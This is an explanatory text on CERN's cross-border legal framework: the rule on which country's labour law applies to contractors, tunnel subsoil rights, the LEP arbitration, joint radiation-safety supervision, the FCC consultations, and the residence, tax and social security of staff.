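CERN first raised the problem with both host states in June 1994. A working group recommended a Franco-Swiss treaty in 1996, and CERN's lawyers drafted one in 1998, but the governments did not conclude it. The Director-General asked again on 21 January 2003, at a meeting with the French and Swiss representatives to the United Nations in Geneva. France and Switzerland then set up a new working group, and the unions suspended their protests when they learned of the talks. By November 2006, the negotiators had agreed on drafts of two treaties.

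France submitted the drafts to the European Commission in March 2007. The EU already had common rules on which country's law governs a contract, so the Commission considered that the EU had authority over the subject and that France could not conclude a treaty on it alone. In November 2008, the Commission asked France to keep the existing arrangement and not to conclude the agreement.

In July 2009, the EU solved the problem with a regulation that allows a member state to make such a treaty with a non-member if the Commission authorizes it. France submitted the drafts again in December, and the Commission authorized them on 19 March 2010. The Commission accepted that CERN's situation was unusual and that the treaties had a clearly limited scope, according to a second French bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation du protocole d’amendement de la convention*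 (2012). The treaties cover only services that firms provide to CERN on both sides of the border.

EU rules delayed France, Switzerland and CERN by about three years because France is an EU member, even though the EU is not a party to either treaty and neither Switzerland nor CERN belongs to it.

CERN's Council approved the agreements in June 2010, and the parties signed them on 18 October. Ratification took more than three years, though CERN had expected it to take one. The Swiss parliament approved the agreements on 21 June 2013. The Franco-Swiss protocol entered into force on 15 January 2014 and the agreement with CERN three days later.

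### The options that failed

The unions wanted one special labour law for the whole site. The negotiators doubted that employers, unions and the authorities of both countries would agree in a reasonable time on a compromise between French and Swiss rules on pay and hours. The special law would also have needed updating as French and Swiss law changed.

Another option was to apply the law of the country where the contractor had its seat. This would have been easy to administer, but a firm could have chosen its labour law by opening an office on the cheaper side of the border. It was also unclear which law would apply to a firm with no office in either country.

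The negotiators came closest to adopting a full referral, under which the state with most of the work would have applied all its labour law to the contract. Geneva's representatives preferred this option because it was simpler. France could not accept it because of the EU's rules on posted workers, employees whom a firm sends to work temporarily in another country while still employing them. Posting is common in the region. Nearly 82,000 people worked in Switzerland as posted workers in 2024, according to *Posted workers*, an interview published by the Swiss economic affairs secretariat (SECO).

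An EU directive of 1996 lists the matters in which posted workers get the protection of the country where they work. If a Spanish firm won a contract at CERN and sent its own staff, France could apply its rules on pay and hours to them, but not its whole labour code. A full referral would have gone beyond the directive's list, so the negotiators limited the predominant-share rule to the matters on it, which Swiss law on posted workers also covers.

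### Why there are two treaties

The first treaty is a protocol between France and Switzerland that amends their 1965 convention, the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement*. Only the two states could make an exception to territoriality and allow each other's inspectors to cross the border. The protocol adds this exception to Article II of the convention and puts the details in a new Annex 2.

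CERN is not a party to that convention, so the protocol could not bind it. Yet the rule depends on CERN, which writes the invitations to tender. The second treaty, between France, Switzerland and CERN, therefore obliges CERN to work out where most of the work under each contract will take place and to tell the bidders. CERN must also require its contractors to tell their employees and subcontractors in writing which law applies. If CERN has given firms the required information and a firm still underpays its staff, they cannot hold CERN liable.

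Any of the three parties can leave the second treaty with twelve months' notice, but contracts that CERN has already signed remain subject to the rule. If CERN left, Annex 2 would still bind the two states, but CERN would have no treaty duty to make the decisions that the annex depends on.

### How CERN decides where most of the work is

Both treaties give the same five criteria. CERN chooses one or more of them for each contract, depending on their relevance, and has to rely on objective and quantifiable facts. The Conseil fédéral suisse suggested which contracts each might suit:

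| Criterion | Contracts it might suit |
|---|---|
| Location of the workstations | Guarding and access control |
| Expected number and duration of the services | Demolition, masonry, plumbing, fencing |
| Number of installations or components | Maintenance of lifts, fire detectors, heating and air conditioning |
| Number or floor area of the premises | Cleaning, painting, care of green spaces |
| Number of distribution points | Mail delivery |

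CERN states the applicable law in the invitation to tender, so that all bidders can price the same labour costs. That law applies until the contract ends, including any extensions. CERN normally awards service contracts for three years and can renew recurring ones for up to four more, so the same law may apply for seven years.

If the larger share moves to the other country after CERN has received bids but before it signs the contract, CERN must issue a new invitation to tender. After CERN signs, the same country's law continues to apply, but CERN must ensure that the actual work matches its forecast. According to CERN's *Frequently Asked Questions* for contractors, CERN would issue a new invitation to tender if a change affected the larger share in the long term.

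### What the rule covers

The law that CERN announces applies in seven matters:

- maximum working hours and minimum rest periods
- paid leave and public holidays
- minimum pay, including overtime rates
- the conditions for hiring out temporary agency workers
- health and safety at work
- protection of pregnant women, new mothers, children and young people
- equal treatment of men and women, and other rules against discrimination.

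For these matters, Annex 2 counts collective agreements as law if the state has declared them generally applicable. Without this provision, the rule on minimum pay would have had little effect on the Swiss side, where there was no national minimum wage.

The rule does not cover hiring, suspension, dismissal, staff representation, social insurance, tax or a worker's right to live in either country. It also does not apply to a contract for work on only one side of the border or to a firm that only delivers goods.

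A worker who needs a work permit applies only to the state with the larger share of the contract. The permit is valid across CERN's whole site, but only for that contract. If that state does not require a permit, the worker needs none anywhere on the site, even if the other state would normally require one.

Bataille pointed out that residence could cause a conflict here. For people from outside the EU, the right to work in a country and the right to live there often depend on each other. A worker could therefore have a Swiss permit to work on the whole site but lack the French residence papers she needs.

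Either state may send labour inspectors and immigration police to any part of the site to check that contractors comply with its law. These officials follow their own procedures, inspect jointly if their state's law requires it, and must respect CERN's privileges and immunities. French and Swiss labour inspectors carried out joint checks at CERN before 2014, but now they know in advance which law applies.

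The state whose labour law applies to the contract also prosecutes any breaches. Unlike with thefts under Annex 1, neither the offender's nationality nor where on the site the offence took place matters. For example, if a firm underpays someone in France on a contract under Swiss rules, the Swiss authorities deal with it.

In Geneva, joint committees of employers and unions carry out some checks. The République et canton de Genève's *Travailleurs détachés* (2017), a guide to the rule for contractors, says that these committees can fine firms, which may also have to make up unpaid wages. In certain cases, the committees' inspectors can also stop the work. Annex 2 mentions only labour inspectors and immigration police, so it is unclear whether the committees' inspectors may cross into the French part of the site.

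### A cleaning contract on both sides

Suppose CERN invites bids to clean 30,000 m² of buildings in Switzerland and 20,000 m² in France. If CERN uses floor area as its criterion, 60% of the work is in Switzerland. The winning firm must then follow Swiss rules on the seven matters for everyone it assigns to the contract.

A cleaner who works only on the French part of the site still comes under the Swiss rules. She would get Swiss minimum pay but, by the figures Bataille gave in 2013, four weeks of leave rather than five. If her employment contract already gave her five weeks when her firm signed with CERN, she would keep them. She would probably have to work more hours a week before overtime began. She would presumably have the Swiss national day, 1 August, off and work on the French one, 14 July.

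Her employer could also need a Swiss work permit for her. According to the Geneva guide, firms from most EU countries must obtain one for each worker they post for more than 90 days, and must apply at least six weeks before the work begins. Shorter postings need only an online declaration, which in cleaning is compulsory from the first day. Read literally, these rules cover even a French woman who lives in France and cleans only buildings in France, because Swiss rules apply to the whole contract.

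Only some Swiss minimum wages apply to posted workers. The guide lists those in collective agreements that the authorities have extended to a whole industry and those in standard employment contracts that the authorities issue under Article 360a of the Swiss Code of Obligations.

Geneva's minimum wage is in neither group. The canton introduced it in 2020, three years after the guide. In 2025, it was 24.48 francs an hour, more than twice the French minimum of 11.88 euros. Both amounts normally change every year. A firm based in Geneva has to pay the cantonal minimum to people who usually work in the canton, but a French firm that sends cleaners to CERN should first look for an extended collective agreement. Annex 2 refers to the rules for posted workers, so the cantonal minimum would apply to those cleaners only if it is one of those rules.

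If the areas were reversed, with 30,000 m² in France, the French minimum wage would apply to the whole contract, including the cleaners in Switzerland. The employer would still have to respect any better terms in their existing employment contracts.

**A subcontractor that works only in France.** Suppose the main contractor hires another firm to clean the windows of the French buildings. Annex 2 does not apply to this firm because all its work is on one side of the border, so its employees are covered by French rules on pay and hours. The cleaner and the window cleaner could therefore work in the same room under different laws. If the firm also cleaned windows in Switzerland, it would have to follow the Swiss rules on both sides.

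According to the Swiss Federal Council, a firm cannot use subcontractors to change the law that applies to a contract. This is true of subcontractors that work on both sides of the border. But unless its contract with CERN prevented it, the main contractor could give all 20,000 m² in France to a separate firm that works only there and pays French wages. The main contractor would have a reason to do so only when Swiss rules govern the whole contract, because a subcontractor that works only in Switzerland has to follow Swiss law anyway.

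If the main contractor dismisses the cleaner who works in France, French law would normally protect her, although Swiss law sets her hours and minimum pay. The predominant-share rule does not determine her notice period or compensation, because Annex 2 leaves dismissal to the usual rules, in line with territoriality. Under the EU's rules, the law of the country where an employee usually works generally protects her, even if her contract names another law.

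CERN's *Law Applicable to Contractors' Personnel* instead states that the law of the contractor's country of origin governs such matters. If the cleaner's employer is French, both versions lead to French law. If the employer is based in Geneva, CERN's version leads to Swiss law, while Annex 2 most likely leads to French law. A court would presumably follow the treaty. CERN's version works best for a worker who usually works in the firm's own country and is sent to CERN for a few months.

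### The objections

The unions had reason to prefer a uniform law. The predominant-share rule sets the same conditions for everyone a contractor employs on one contract, but not for everyone on the site. CERN tells contractors to apply the rule "per contract" and not "per firm", so a firm with one contract under Swiss rules and another under French rules must treat the two groups of employees differently. A cleaner who works on both contracts comes under a different labour law when she moves between them, possibly on the same day.

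The governments replied that a special law would be difficult to write, and the negotiations suggest they were right. After CERN's request in 2003, the parties took more than seven years to sign agreements that only choose between two existing laws. A uniform law covering all labour matters would probably also have conflicted with the EU's limits on what a host state may impose on posted workers.

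The unions eventually accepted the rule as a considerable improvement. Geneva's employers' association supported it because it would apply only at CERN, while the city's union federation was more reserved. During the talks, the parties added a promise that CERN would help keep both sides informed of how the rule was working.

CERN also has a possible conflict of interest, because it pays for the services and decides which country's labour costs go into the bids. In a labour-intensive contract such as cleaning, choosing French law could save it a lot of money. Sometimes CERN could arrive at either country's law, depending on which criterion it chose.

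In the invented contract, the Swiss buildings might be stores that need cleaning once a week, while the French ones are offices that need it every working day. The firm would then clean 30,000 m² a week in Switzerland and 100,000 m² in France. Floor area points to Swiss law, but the number of services points to French law, so CERN could defend either choice with objective figures. CERN also decides which buildings to put in one contract. If it tendered the two sides separately, each contract would follow the law of the country where the work is done.

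The treaties limit this discretion. CERN cannot add to the five criteria, and it must choose the law before it knows who will win the contract, so it cannot use the choice to favour a particular bidder. It must also check later that the actual work matches its forecast. France or Switzerland can call a meeting about a decision it considers wrong and, if that fails, take the matter to a single arbitrator. Contractors, workers and unions do not have this right under the treaties, so they would have to persuade one of the governments to act for them.

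It is also hard to see who else could decide. Contractors would have a stronger incentive to choose the cheaper law. The two governments would be more independent, but they would have to agree on about a hundred contracts, and each has an interest in helping its own firms. The French government expected the rule to help French firms, which already had nearly half of CERN's service contracts, win still more. The Swiss government said the rule would keep firms from moving to France.

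Members of the French parliament were more concerned about what the rule leaves out. In committee, Odile Saugues and Élisabeth Guigou stressed that social security contributions affect fair competition as much as wages do, and Bataille confirmed that the agreements do not cover them. Jean-Luc Reitzer, a deputy who cited a similar dispute at EuroAirport, said that problems could arise precisely over dismissal and staff representation. Danielle Auroi found the agreement not clear enough and abstained for the Green group. The committee approved both bills without changes. The reply on dismissal and staff representation is that the EU's list of matters left the negotiators little room, but this does not help an employer who has to apply two laws to the same person.

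### The rule since 2014

The rule took effect gradually, because it applies only to contracts that CERN put out to tender after January 2014. CERN could extend older contracts under the old system. If a contract tendered in late 2013 ran for the usual maximum of seven years, the last cleaners and guards under the old system would have moved to the new one in about 2021.

Most of the evidence since then is administrative. Geneva set up a procedure to apply the rule, including a permit for the site called GCern. The permit is open to most EU citizens and to some people from other countries who have lived in the border area for at least six months. Holders may use it only for the service it authorizes. CERN states which law applies to each contract in a fixed section of the tender documents, and it still lists the 2017 Geneva guide among its documents for firms.

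These documents show that contractors have clear instructions, but not how often inspectors find underpaid workers or whether CERN has chosen its criteria fairly. The end of the strikes is not evidence that the rule worked either, because the unions suspended the strikes during the negotiations, years before the rule took effect.

The Swiss rules for posted workers may soon change. Switzerland has negotiated a package of agreements with the EU under which it would adopt EU law on posted workers. According to the FDFA, the Swiss foreign ministry, it would have three years to do so after the package comes into force. Annex 2 refers to each state's rules for posted workers in general terms, so the new rules would probably apply at CERN without another treaty. Switzerland also plans to join the EU's system for exchanging information about posting firms, which would help it enforce fines in other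 countries. For example, if a CERN contract fell under Swiss rules, Switzerland could more easily collect a fine from a cleaning firm whose office and bank account are in France.

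## Tunnels and radiation safety under the border

CERN's largest machines run under fields and villages outside its fenced site. Its treaties with France and Switzerland protect the tunnels from searches and seizure, but they do not give CERN the ground under private land. CERN also cannot expropriate land, so for each new tunnel it depends on its host states and their property law.

### Who owns the ground below a field

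Under Article 552 of the French Civil Code, whoever owns land also owns what lies beneath it. The article sets no lower limit and does not require the owner to show an interest in using the ground. Article 667 of the Swiss Civil Code extends ownership downwards only as far as the owner has such an interest, which a Swiss homeowner with a cellar and a well would find hard to show for rock 100 metres down.

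A tunnel at that depth therefore needs different permissions in the two countries. In Switzerland, the canton generally controls ground too deep for private owners to use, so CERN mainly needs the consent of public authorities. In France, CERN needs a right from each owner above the route, either by buying the layer of ground that the tunnel will occupy or by obtaining an easement, a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose.

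If French owners refuse, the state can declare the project to be of public utility after a public inquiry. A judge can then transfer the property to the state and set the compensation. A 1971 decree made such a declaration for the 300 GeV accelerator, later named the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS).

CERN's next ring, built for the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), was much longer. It was about 27 kilometres round and 60 to 150 metres deep, with three-quarters of its length in France, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Schiedsgerichtsbarkeit und gerichtliche Immunität einer internationalen Organisation*, a judgment on a dispute over the ring's construction. Roughly 20 kilometres therefore came under the stricter French rule. Whether France acquired the subsoil or an easement under a particular field has to be checked in the French land registers, because CERN's treaties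 do not replace the ordinary transfer of property.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) now occupies the same tunnel. CERN had to dig new caverns and connecting tunnels for it, but not a new ring.

### The dispute over the LEP contract

On 23 February 1983, CERN gave the LEP tunnelling contract to Groupement Fougerolle, a consortium of five firms from France, Italy, Spain, Germany and Switzerland. The consortium had 48 months to finish. The work ran into difficulties from the start, and the consortium hired subcontractors and asked CERN for more time and money. On 25 May 1986, before the work was complete, the consortium began arbitration and claimed 430 million Swiss francs.

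The contract incorporated CERN's general conditions, which provided for three arbitrators sitting in Geneva. If the parties could not agree on the chair, the president of the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal would appoint one. Under the conditions, Zurich's code of civil procedure applied to any gaps in the procedure, but the parties replaced it with general principles of civil procedure. They also agreed that the award would be final.

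In December 1991, the arbitrators awarded the consortium 44.6 million francs, about a tenth of its claim, for the cost of speeding up the work. They refused to consider the cost of the subcontracted work, because the subcontractors were not parties and the consortium could not claim on their behalf.

The consortium asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to annul the award. On 21 December 1992, the court declared the appeal inadmissible because of CERN's immunity under its 1955 agreement with Switzerland. A foreign state can lose its immunity in Swiss courts when it acts like a private business, but the court held that this exception does not apply to international organizations. The arbitration clause met CERN's duty to offer its contractors an alternative to the courts.

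The consortium could still have succeeded if CERN had waived its immunity by agreeing to arbitrate. The court said it had not, because CERN had designed the procedure to work without any national law or judge. The judges doubted that they could have heard even an appeal from CERN, but they did not need to decide this.

The consortium then took over the subcontractors' claims and started a second arbitration. In 1997, the new tribunal ruled that the arbitration clause did not cover claims acquired in this way. CERN refused a third arbitration, and the consortium asked the Swiss government to compel it to take part. The Conseil fédéral (2004) declined, reasoning that CERN's duty to settle disputes does not oblige it to arbitrate every claim, however unjustified. The consortium went back to the court, invoking the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Swiss Federal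 Supreme Court dismissed the case because two arbitrations had given the consortium adequate access to a tribunal (*Access to court and immunity of CERN under Article 6 ECHR*, 2004).

This was a harsh result, since neither tribunal had decided whether CERN owed anything for the subcontracted work. The first ruled that the consortium was the wrong claimant, and the second ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the claims. The government and the court gave more weight to the consortium's opportunity to make its case than to whether a tribunal ever decided its claims.

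The 1992 decision interprets CERN's agreement with Switzerland, so it does not bind French courts. But the arbitration covered the whole tunnel, and nobody had to work out which of the extra costs arose in France.

### Two systems of supervision for one machine

CERN's accelerators produce radiation while they run, and over time the beams make nearby equipment radioactive. Until 2011, CERN addressed these risks in separate agreements with each host state. It had a 1972 convention with France and a 1993 agreement with Switzerland on radiation protection, and a convention of 11 July 2000 with France on the safety of the LHC and SPS installations.

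Slides by Roy (2007), a member of CERN's safety staff, describe how this worked for the LHC. France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, asked a technical institute, IRSN, to examine CERN's documents, including an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules. The examination took more than two years and produced about 300 pages of faxes. The Swiss authorities followed it closely but had no equivalent convention on the safety of the machine.

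The review went well, and IRSN made no formal recommendations, which Roy called a first. But the rules and procedures differed on the two sides of the border, even though CERN (2010) told its Council that the facilities are a single entity from a technical point of view. A fault in the French part of the ring can stop the beam in the Swiss part. Separate reviews could have led to conflicting demands about the same equipment, while a review by France alone left Switzerland dependent on another state's regulator.

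The parties therefore signed a tripartite agreement on 15 November 2010. It replaced all three earlier treaties and entered into force on 16 September 2011, according to ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN’s facilities*. France had submitted the draft to the European Commission under the Euratom treaty, which covers nuclear matters in the EU, and the Commission accepted it. The labour rules described earlier still govern contractors' ordinary safety at work.

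### How the hosts supervise CERN together

The French authority is now ASNR, which France created on 1 January 2025 by merging ASN with IRSN. Its Swiss counterpart is the Federal Office of Public Health. Under the text CERN submitted to its Council in September 2010, the two authorities and CERN meet at least twice a year.

CERN writes the safety rules, and the authorities certify in writing that these offer guarantees equivalent to those of their national regulations, after taking CERN's operating needs into account. The authorities also approve CERN's methods for estimating how much radiation reaches its staff, the public and the environment.

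This preserves the distinction between a French nuclear operator, which has to comply with French law directly, and CERN, which has to show that its own rules are as good. The distinction mattered to CERN. Roy had argued that an international organization should never waive its rights, for example by accepting a national licensing scheme.

The two authorities plan their visits together and agree on the dates and topics with CERN. They may visit jointly, bring their own experts and arrange extra visits if necessary. They send CERN a letter after each visit, and CERN must respond to any observations or requests in it.

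Every facility has a safety file and a set of operating rules. For a new facility, CERN must provide an impact study and a preliminary file at the design stage, then a fuller file before start-up. It completes the final version after start-up, once it has answered the authorities' comments. Before dismantling a facility, CERN must provide another impact study and preliminary file.

Suppose CERN wants to send more intense beams into an existing beam dump, the block that absorbs particles at the end of a run. The block and the surrounding concrete would become more radioactive. If the modification would significantly affect safety, CERN must send both authorities an updated safety file and any changed rules before making it. The authorities and their technical advisers examine the documents, and the three parties discuss them at a meeting, where CERN submits them for certification. CERN updates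 the file again after the modification.

The text does not specify who decides whether an impact is significant, so CERN presumably makes the first assessment. It also does not expressly require CERN to wait for certification before starting the work, and it gives the authorities no power to impose fines. If a disagreement persists, it goes first to the president of CERN's Council and then to a single arbitrator. Each host still keeps the right to take measures for its own security, including asking CERN to suspend operations.

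These formal powers are weaker than those a regulator normally has over a nuclear plant. But in practice, CERN would find it hard to ignore a joint objection, because it needs both hosts for permits, roads, emergency services and waste disposal.

### How the hosts share radioactive waste

France and Switzerland must take CERN's radioactive waste and dispose of it through their national systems. They do not divide it by which side of the border it came from. CERN prepares a study of all its waste and proposes where each type should go, and all three parties approve the choice.

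The study must aim for a fair distribution in quantity, radioactivity and toxicity, as well as for the best technical and economic solution. These aims can conflict. If France took 90 tonnes of slightly radioactive steel and Switzerland took 10 tonnes of much more radioactive components, the division might be fair by radioactivity but not by weight. The agreement sets no percentages, so the parties have to balance these aims.

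CERN keeps a record of what each country has received. It can move radioactive material within a site under its own procedures, but European rules on dangerous goods apply when the material travels between sites on public roads. Each authority takes the other's permits into account for imports and exports.

### The Future Circular Collider

The agreement also covers future installations, according to ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010). The largest under discussion is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), which would succeed the LHC in the 2040s. Its 90.7-kilometre ring would lie at an average depth of 240 metres, according to Lyon Capitale's *Projet FCC*. The tunnel would pass under Lake Geneva, the canton of Geneva and two French departments, Ain and Haute-Savoie.

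Eight surface sites would give access to the tunnel, with five in Haute-Savoie, two in Ain and one at Presinge in the canton of Geneva. *Projet du Futur Collisionneur Circulaire* (2026), which CERN and the French grid operator RTE prepared for the public, puts the reserved land at 76.2 hectares, about 70 in France and 6 in Switzerland. The French rule on subsoil would again matter for most of the ring, and the tunnel would be more than three times as long as the LEP's.

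The project is expensive enough that French law requires a public debate under an independent commission, the CNDP. The debate ran from 2 June to 1 October 2026. The CNDP set 3 December for its assessment, according to Lyon Capitale's *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN*. CERN and RTE then have three months to respond and announce whether they will continue their studies. The new high-voltage lines and substations would need a separate consultation and possibly a public-utility declaration.

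A separate consultation ran in Switzerland from 18 May to 2 October, with two independent experts to oversee its fairness. CERN has promised to treat arguments from both countries equally.

Switzerland has also changed its planning law for CERN. In December 2020, Geneva's government asked the federal authorities to take the lead on the FCC to reduce the number of appeals, according to a parliamentary question published by the Canton de Genève. A year later, the federal government decided to prepare a national plan for CERN's projects, which required a change to the law on research and innovation. According to the Feuille fédérale (2024), the change also allows the federal government to approve plans for CERN buildings that are strategic or need more land.

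The National Council, the lower house, passed the bill by 116 votes to 59 in May 2024, and parliament later adopted it. The right-wing Swiss People's Party voted against it because it feared setting a precedent (The Swiss Times, *First yes to planning basis for Cern nuclear research center*, 2024). The Greens welcomed the attention to the environment and the climate in the ordinance drafted to apply the law, but asked the government to weigh the scientific benefits of each project against the damage (Les VERT-E-S, 2025).

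When Geneva consulted the public on the national plan in 2025, the plan had a general part and one site sheet, for Meyrin-Satigny (Feuille fédérale, 2025). It did not yet include a sheet for an FCC site. The federal government's new powers apply only in Switzerland, so the French sites still depend entirely on French procedures.

### Objections and the decision to build

In September 2026, 80 local politicians from both countries called for more transparency and a longer consultation. They were worried about lorries near nature reserves and hundreds of millions of tonnes of excavated rock, according to Lyon Capitale's *Haute Savoie : 80 élus exigent plus de transparence sur le méga-collisionneur*. That quantity seems far too high. CERN and RTE expect 8.2 million cubic metres, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Le mystère de la matière sera-t-il révélé grâce au futur collisionneur circulaire*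 gives 16 million tonnes, which is consistent at about two tonnes per cubic metre. That is still a lot of rock to move by road. CERN replied that the environmental impact studies are still to come and that the consultation was meant to refine the project, not to approve it.

The environmental group Noé21 objected to the risks to the climate and water. One of its members asked at the first Swiss meeting why the consultation was not binding. According to Blick's *La concertation du futur collisionneur du CERN a commencé*, the organizers saw no obvious legal way to stop the project in Switzerland, although one of the independent experts suggested that a popular initiative to amend the constitution might work.

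CERN's Council will decide on the next collider in 2028 at the earliest. Preliminary recommendations summarized by CERN (2026) list the Future Circular Collider (FCC) as the preferred option and a reduced version as the main alternative. A new programme needs a two-thirds majority in the Council. A major project also needs a recommendation from the Finance Committee, passed by both a majority of delegations and a majority weighted by their contributions.

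France and Switzerland cannot approve or block the project by themselves in the Council. But CERN and RTE acknowledge that construction would need permits from both countries after a favourable vote. If either host refused its permits, CERN could not build the ring on the planned route, even with the support of the other 24 members.

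## Residence, tax and social security of CERN staff

CERN's engineers can live in either host state, and some move across the border during a contract. Moving changes their residence papers, the office where they file their annual tax return, and how a working spouse is treated.

### Who the rules cover

CERN's 2004 Protocol grants privileges to employed members of the personnel, such as staff and fellows, and to associated members, such as users, but not to contractors' employees. At the end of 2025, users outnumbered staff, fellows and graduates combined by about three to one. Most users gain little from the tax exemption because it does not cover the salaries their home institutes pay.

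Family members who live with an official share the exemption from immigration restrictions, but their own earnings remain taxable.

A host state can give its own nationals fewer privileges. France, for example, can refuse a French engineer duty-free import of furniture, some currency and customs facilities, and help with evacuation in an international crisis, but it must still exempt her CERN salary from tax. It can treat a foreigner who already lived permanently in France when he joined CERN the same way.

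According to the French tax guide on impots.gouv.fr, some other organizations' treaties deny the salary exemption to French citizens, or to foreigners who had lived in France for more than a year before their appointment. Sweden, which joined CERN's Protocol in 2020, made a reservation that limits the exemption for its own citizens and residents.

### Residence cards from two foreign ministries

The Swiss foreign ministry issues a legitimation card (*carte de légitimation*), and the French foreign ministry issues a special residence permit (*titre de séjour spécial*). Both are residence permits, and holders can visit the rest of the Schengen area for up to 90 days in any 180-day period.

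The French document depends on the person's address, nationality and grade. CERN's *French cards* sets out the rules for staff:

| Home and status | French document |
|---|---|
| France, grades 1 to 4 | AT special residence permit |
| France, grades 5 to 8 | FI special residence permit |
| France, grades 9 and 10 | CD special residence permit |
| France, but French or already a long-term resident | None, except a CR card for those with diplomatic status |
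| Switzerland, any nationality | EF certificate of functions |

French citizens and long-term residents also received cards until August 2013. CERN now emails their names to the French ministry so that it knows they have immunity for their official acts.

Staff who live in Switzerland need a French document, the EF certificate, because part of their workplace is in France. The certificate proves that they belong to CERN's personnel and, according to CERN (2015), lets them make temporary duty trips to France without a French visa, but it does not allow them to live there. Someone from outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland must hold a Swiss long-stay visa or legitimation card before getting the certificate, as CERN's *Documents issued by the french ministry of foreign affairs and international development* explains.

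To get the special French permit, the spouse of a CERN employee must apply within two months of moving to France. After that, France treats the spouse as an ordinary resident, who can no longer get the permit. The spouse must also live with the employee and not be French. Children qualify if they are dependent, under 20 and, once old enough, at school in the area. They must return their permit cards by the age of 21.

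CERN's *Stay in the Host-States* limits these cards to users who are present at CERN at least 55% of the time on average and have a contract of more than three months. Non-Europeans who spend less time there, or come full-time for a shorter period, need a hosting agreement (*convention d'accueil*).

Having two host states can also restrict where someone lives. An Indian physicist employed directly by CERN can live in France, but one whom the University of Geneva employs and sends to CERN cannot, because Switzerland does not issue a frontier worker's permit on the basis of the French special permit.

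At the end of a contract, employees must return their own cards and those of their families. The special permits do not turn into ordinary ones. Someone from outside the EEA and Switzerland who wants to stay in France must apply to the local prefecture, no earlier than two months before the contract ends. The application must include a certificate that the special permit has been returned. Anyone who needs a visa for short stays must then have one to travel outside France, even to Geneva.

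In Switzerland, a spouse's job can help the family stay. A spouse working there on a Ci permit, which is for relatives of international officials, can apply for an ordinary B permit through their employer, but the cantonal labour authority has to agree. A spouse who is Swiss, or an EU citizen with an ordinary permit, can instead apply for the former CERN employee to stay as a family member, according to CAGI, a welcome centre for international staff in Geneva.

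### How a CERN salary is taxed

CERN deducts an internal tax, set on its own scale, from salaries and family benefits in place of national income tax. Its Council approved the system in September 2005, with effect from 1 January of that year.

CERN keeps the tax it collects from its staff. If an engineer who lives in France pays 15,000 francs, none of it goes to the French treasury, and she would pay the same amount if she lived in Switzerland.

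Each year, CERN gives the engineer a certificate with her taxable pay for the previous year and the internal tax it collected. If she lives in France, she must still file a return. According to CERN's *Income tax declaration in France*, she:

1. leaves her CERN pay out of the section for salaries
2. ticks box 8FV, for exempt income that does not affect the tax rate, and box 8UU if she has a bank account outside France
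3. adds a sentence explaining that CERN taxes her pay internally
4. sends the certificate to her tax office.

France can fine CERN staff 1,500 euros for each foreign bank account they fail to declare, even if they use it only to receive their salary.

Swiss staff who live in Switzerland also file a tax return that leaves out their CERN pay, and attach the certificate. Foreign staff who live there normally don't have to file if their CERN pay is their only income. According to CERN's *Income tax declaration in Switzerland*, they must file if, for example, they own property in Switzerland or have a spouse who is Swiss or who works. Swiss staff who move to France stop paying Swiss tax unless they keep an economic link to Switzerland, such as a flat in Geneva.

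France can treat someone as a tax resident if his main professional activity is there, even if he has no home there. An engineer who lives in Geneva but always works at Prévessin might meet this test. His CERN pay would be exempt anyway, and the tax treaty between France and Switzerland should settle who taxes the rest of his income.

Users who live in France must declare their home salaries, and a tax treaty usually decides which country may tax them. Some also receive a cost-of-living allowance that their home institute pays through CERN. CERN does not tax this allowance, so the exemption does not apply. In 2020, after discussions with the host states and an audit, CERN narrowed the range of payments to associated personnel that count as its own benefits. It now gives recipients of these allowances a separate annual statement and warns them not to tick box 8FV.

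### Whether exempt pay raises the tax on other income

A state can exempt a salary from tax and still count it when setting the tax rate on the household's other income. French tax law calls this the effective rate. The tax authority first calculates the tax on all income, including the exempt part, and then charges the share that corresponds to the taxable part.

The French tax guide gives the example of a married couple with an exempt salary of 45,000 euros after deductions and 19,500 euros of taxable income. The tax on the full 64,500 euros would be 5,558 euros, and the couple owes the share that corresponds to their taxable income, 1,680 euros, before a reduction for low tax bills. If the exempt salary did not count, they would owe nothing, because each half of the 19,500 euros falls within the zero-rate band.

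Box 8FV excludes CERN staff's salaries from the calculation of the effective tax rate. The Protocol has no clause that lets states count exempt pay, whereas the European Patent Organisation's protocol, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 16*, allows this. However, BOFiP, the French tax administration's published doctrine, lists officials of international organizations among those to whom the effective rate can apply. The treatment of CERN staff therefore depends on CERN's own treaties and on the administration's acceptance of box 8FV.

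In Switzerland, CERN tells staff to ask the canton which tax scale applies to a spouse, but does not promise that the canton will ignore the staff member's exempt salary.

### Health insurance, pensions and unemployment

CERN staff are exempt from national social security because CERN runs its own health insurance scheme, pension fund and unemployment insurance. A 1970 agreement with France also deals with social security.

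CERN decides what these schemes cover and what they cost, so a French pension reform does not by itself change a CERN pension. CERN's five-yearly reviews of employment conditions have included health insurance and pensions. An employee who thinks CERN has wrongly refused a benefit must use its internal procedures before going to the International Labour Organization's tribunal. Under a new internal system described in the CERN Staff Association's *ECHO*, an outside lawyer chairs the three-member panel that hears appeals.

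Gaps in social security coverage appear when someone leaves CERN or has a spouse in a national scheme. National unemployment insurance usually depends on contributions, and someone who works at CERN for five years pays none in that time. CERN's unemployment benefits are meant to fill this gap, but France and Switzerland both tax them as ordinary income. Swiss law lets Swiss nationals employed by international organizations join the state old-age pension scheme voluntarily, but a foreign colleague who later takes a job in Geneva may have years missing from his Swiss pension record.

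A working spouse normally belongs to the social security system of the country where he or she works, so one household can belong to two or three systems. Frontier workers who live in France and work in Switzerland can ask to be exempt from Swiss health insurance. Those who are exempted join the French general scheme and pay a specific contribution.

Neither host exempts CERN pensions from income tax. In France, former European Union officials are the only retired international officials with an exemption linked to their old jobs.

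### The dispute over French social levies

France also finances social security with two levies, the CSG and the CRDS, which apply to income from savings and property as well as to pay and pensions. In February 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against charging them on the savings and property income of people insured in another country's system. CERN staff also belong to a separate system, and their Staff Association argued that they should get refunds. The association's *Informations concernant la fiscalité des Cernois* (2016) includes a model letter for refund claims and explains how to go to the administrative court if the tax office refuses.

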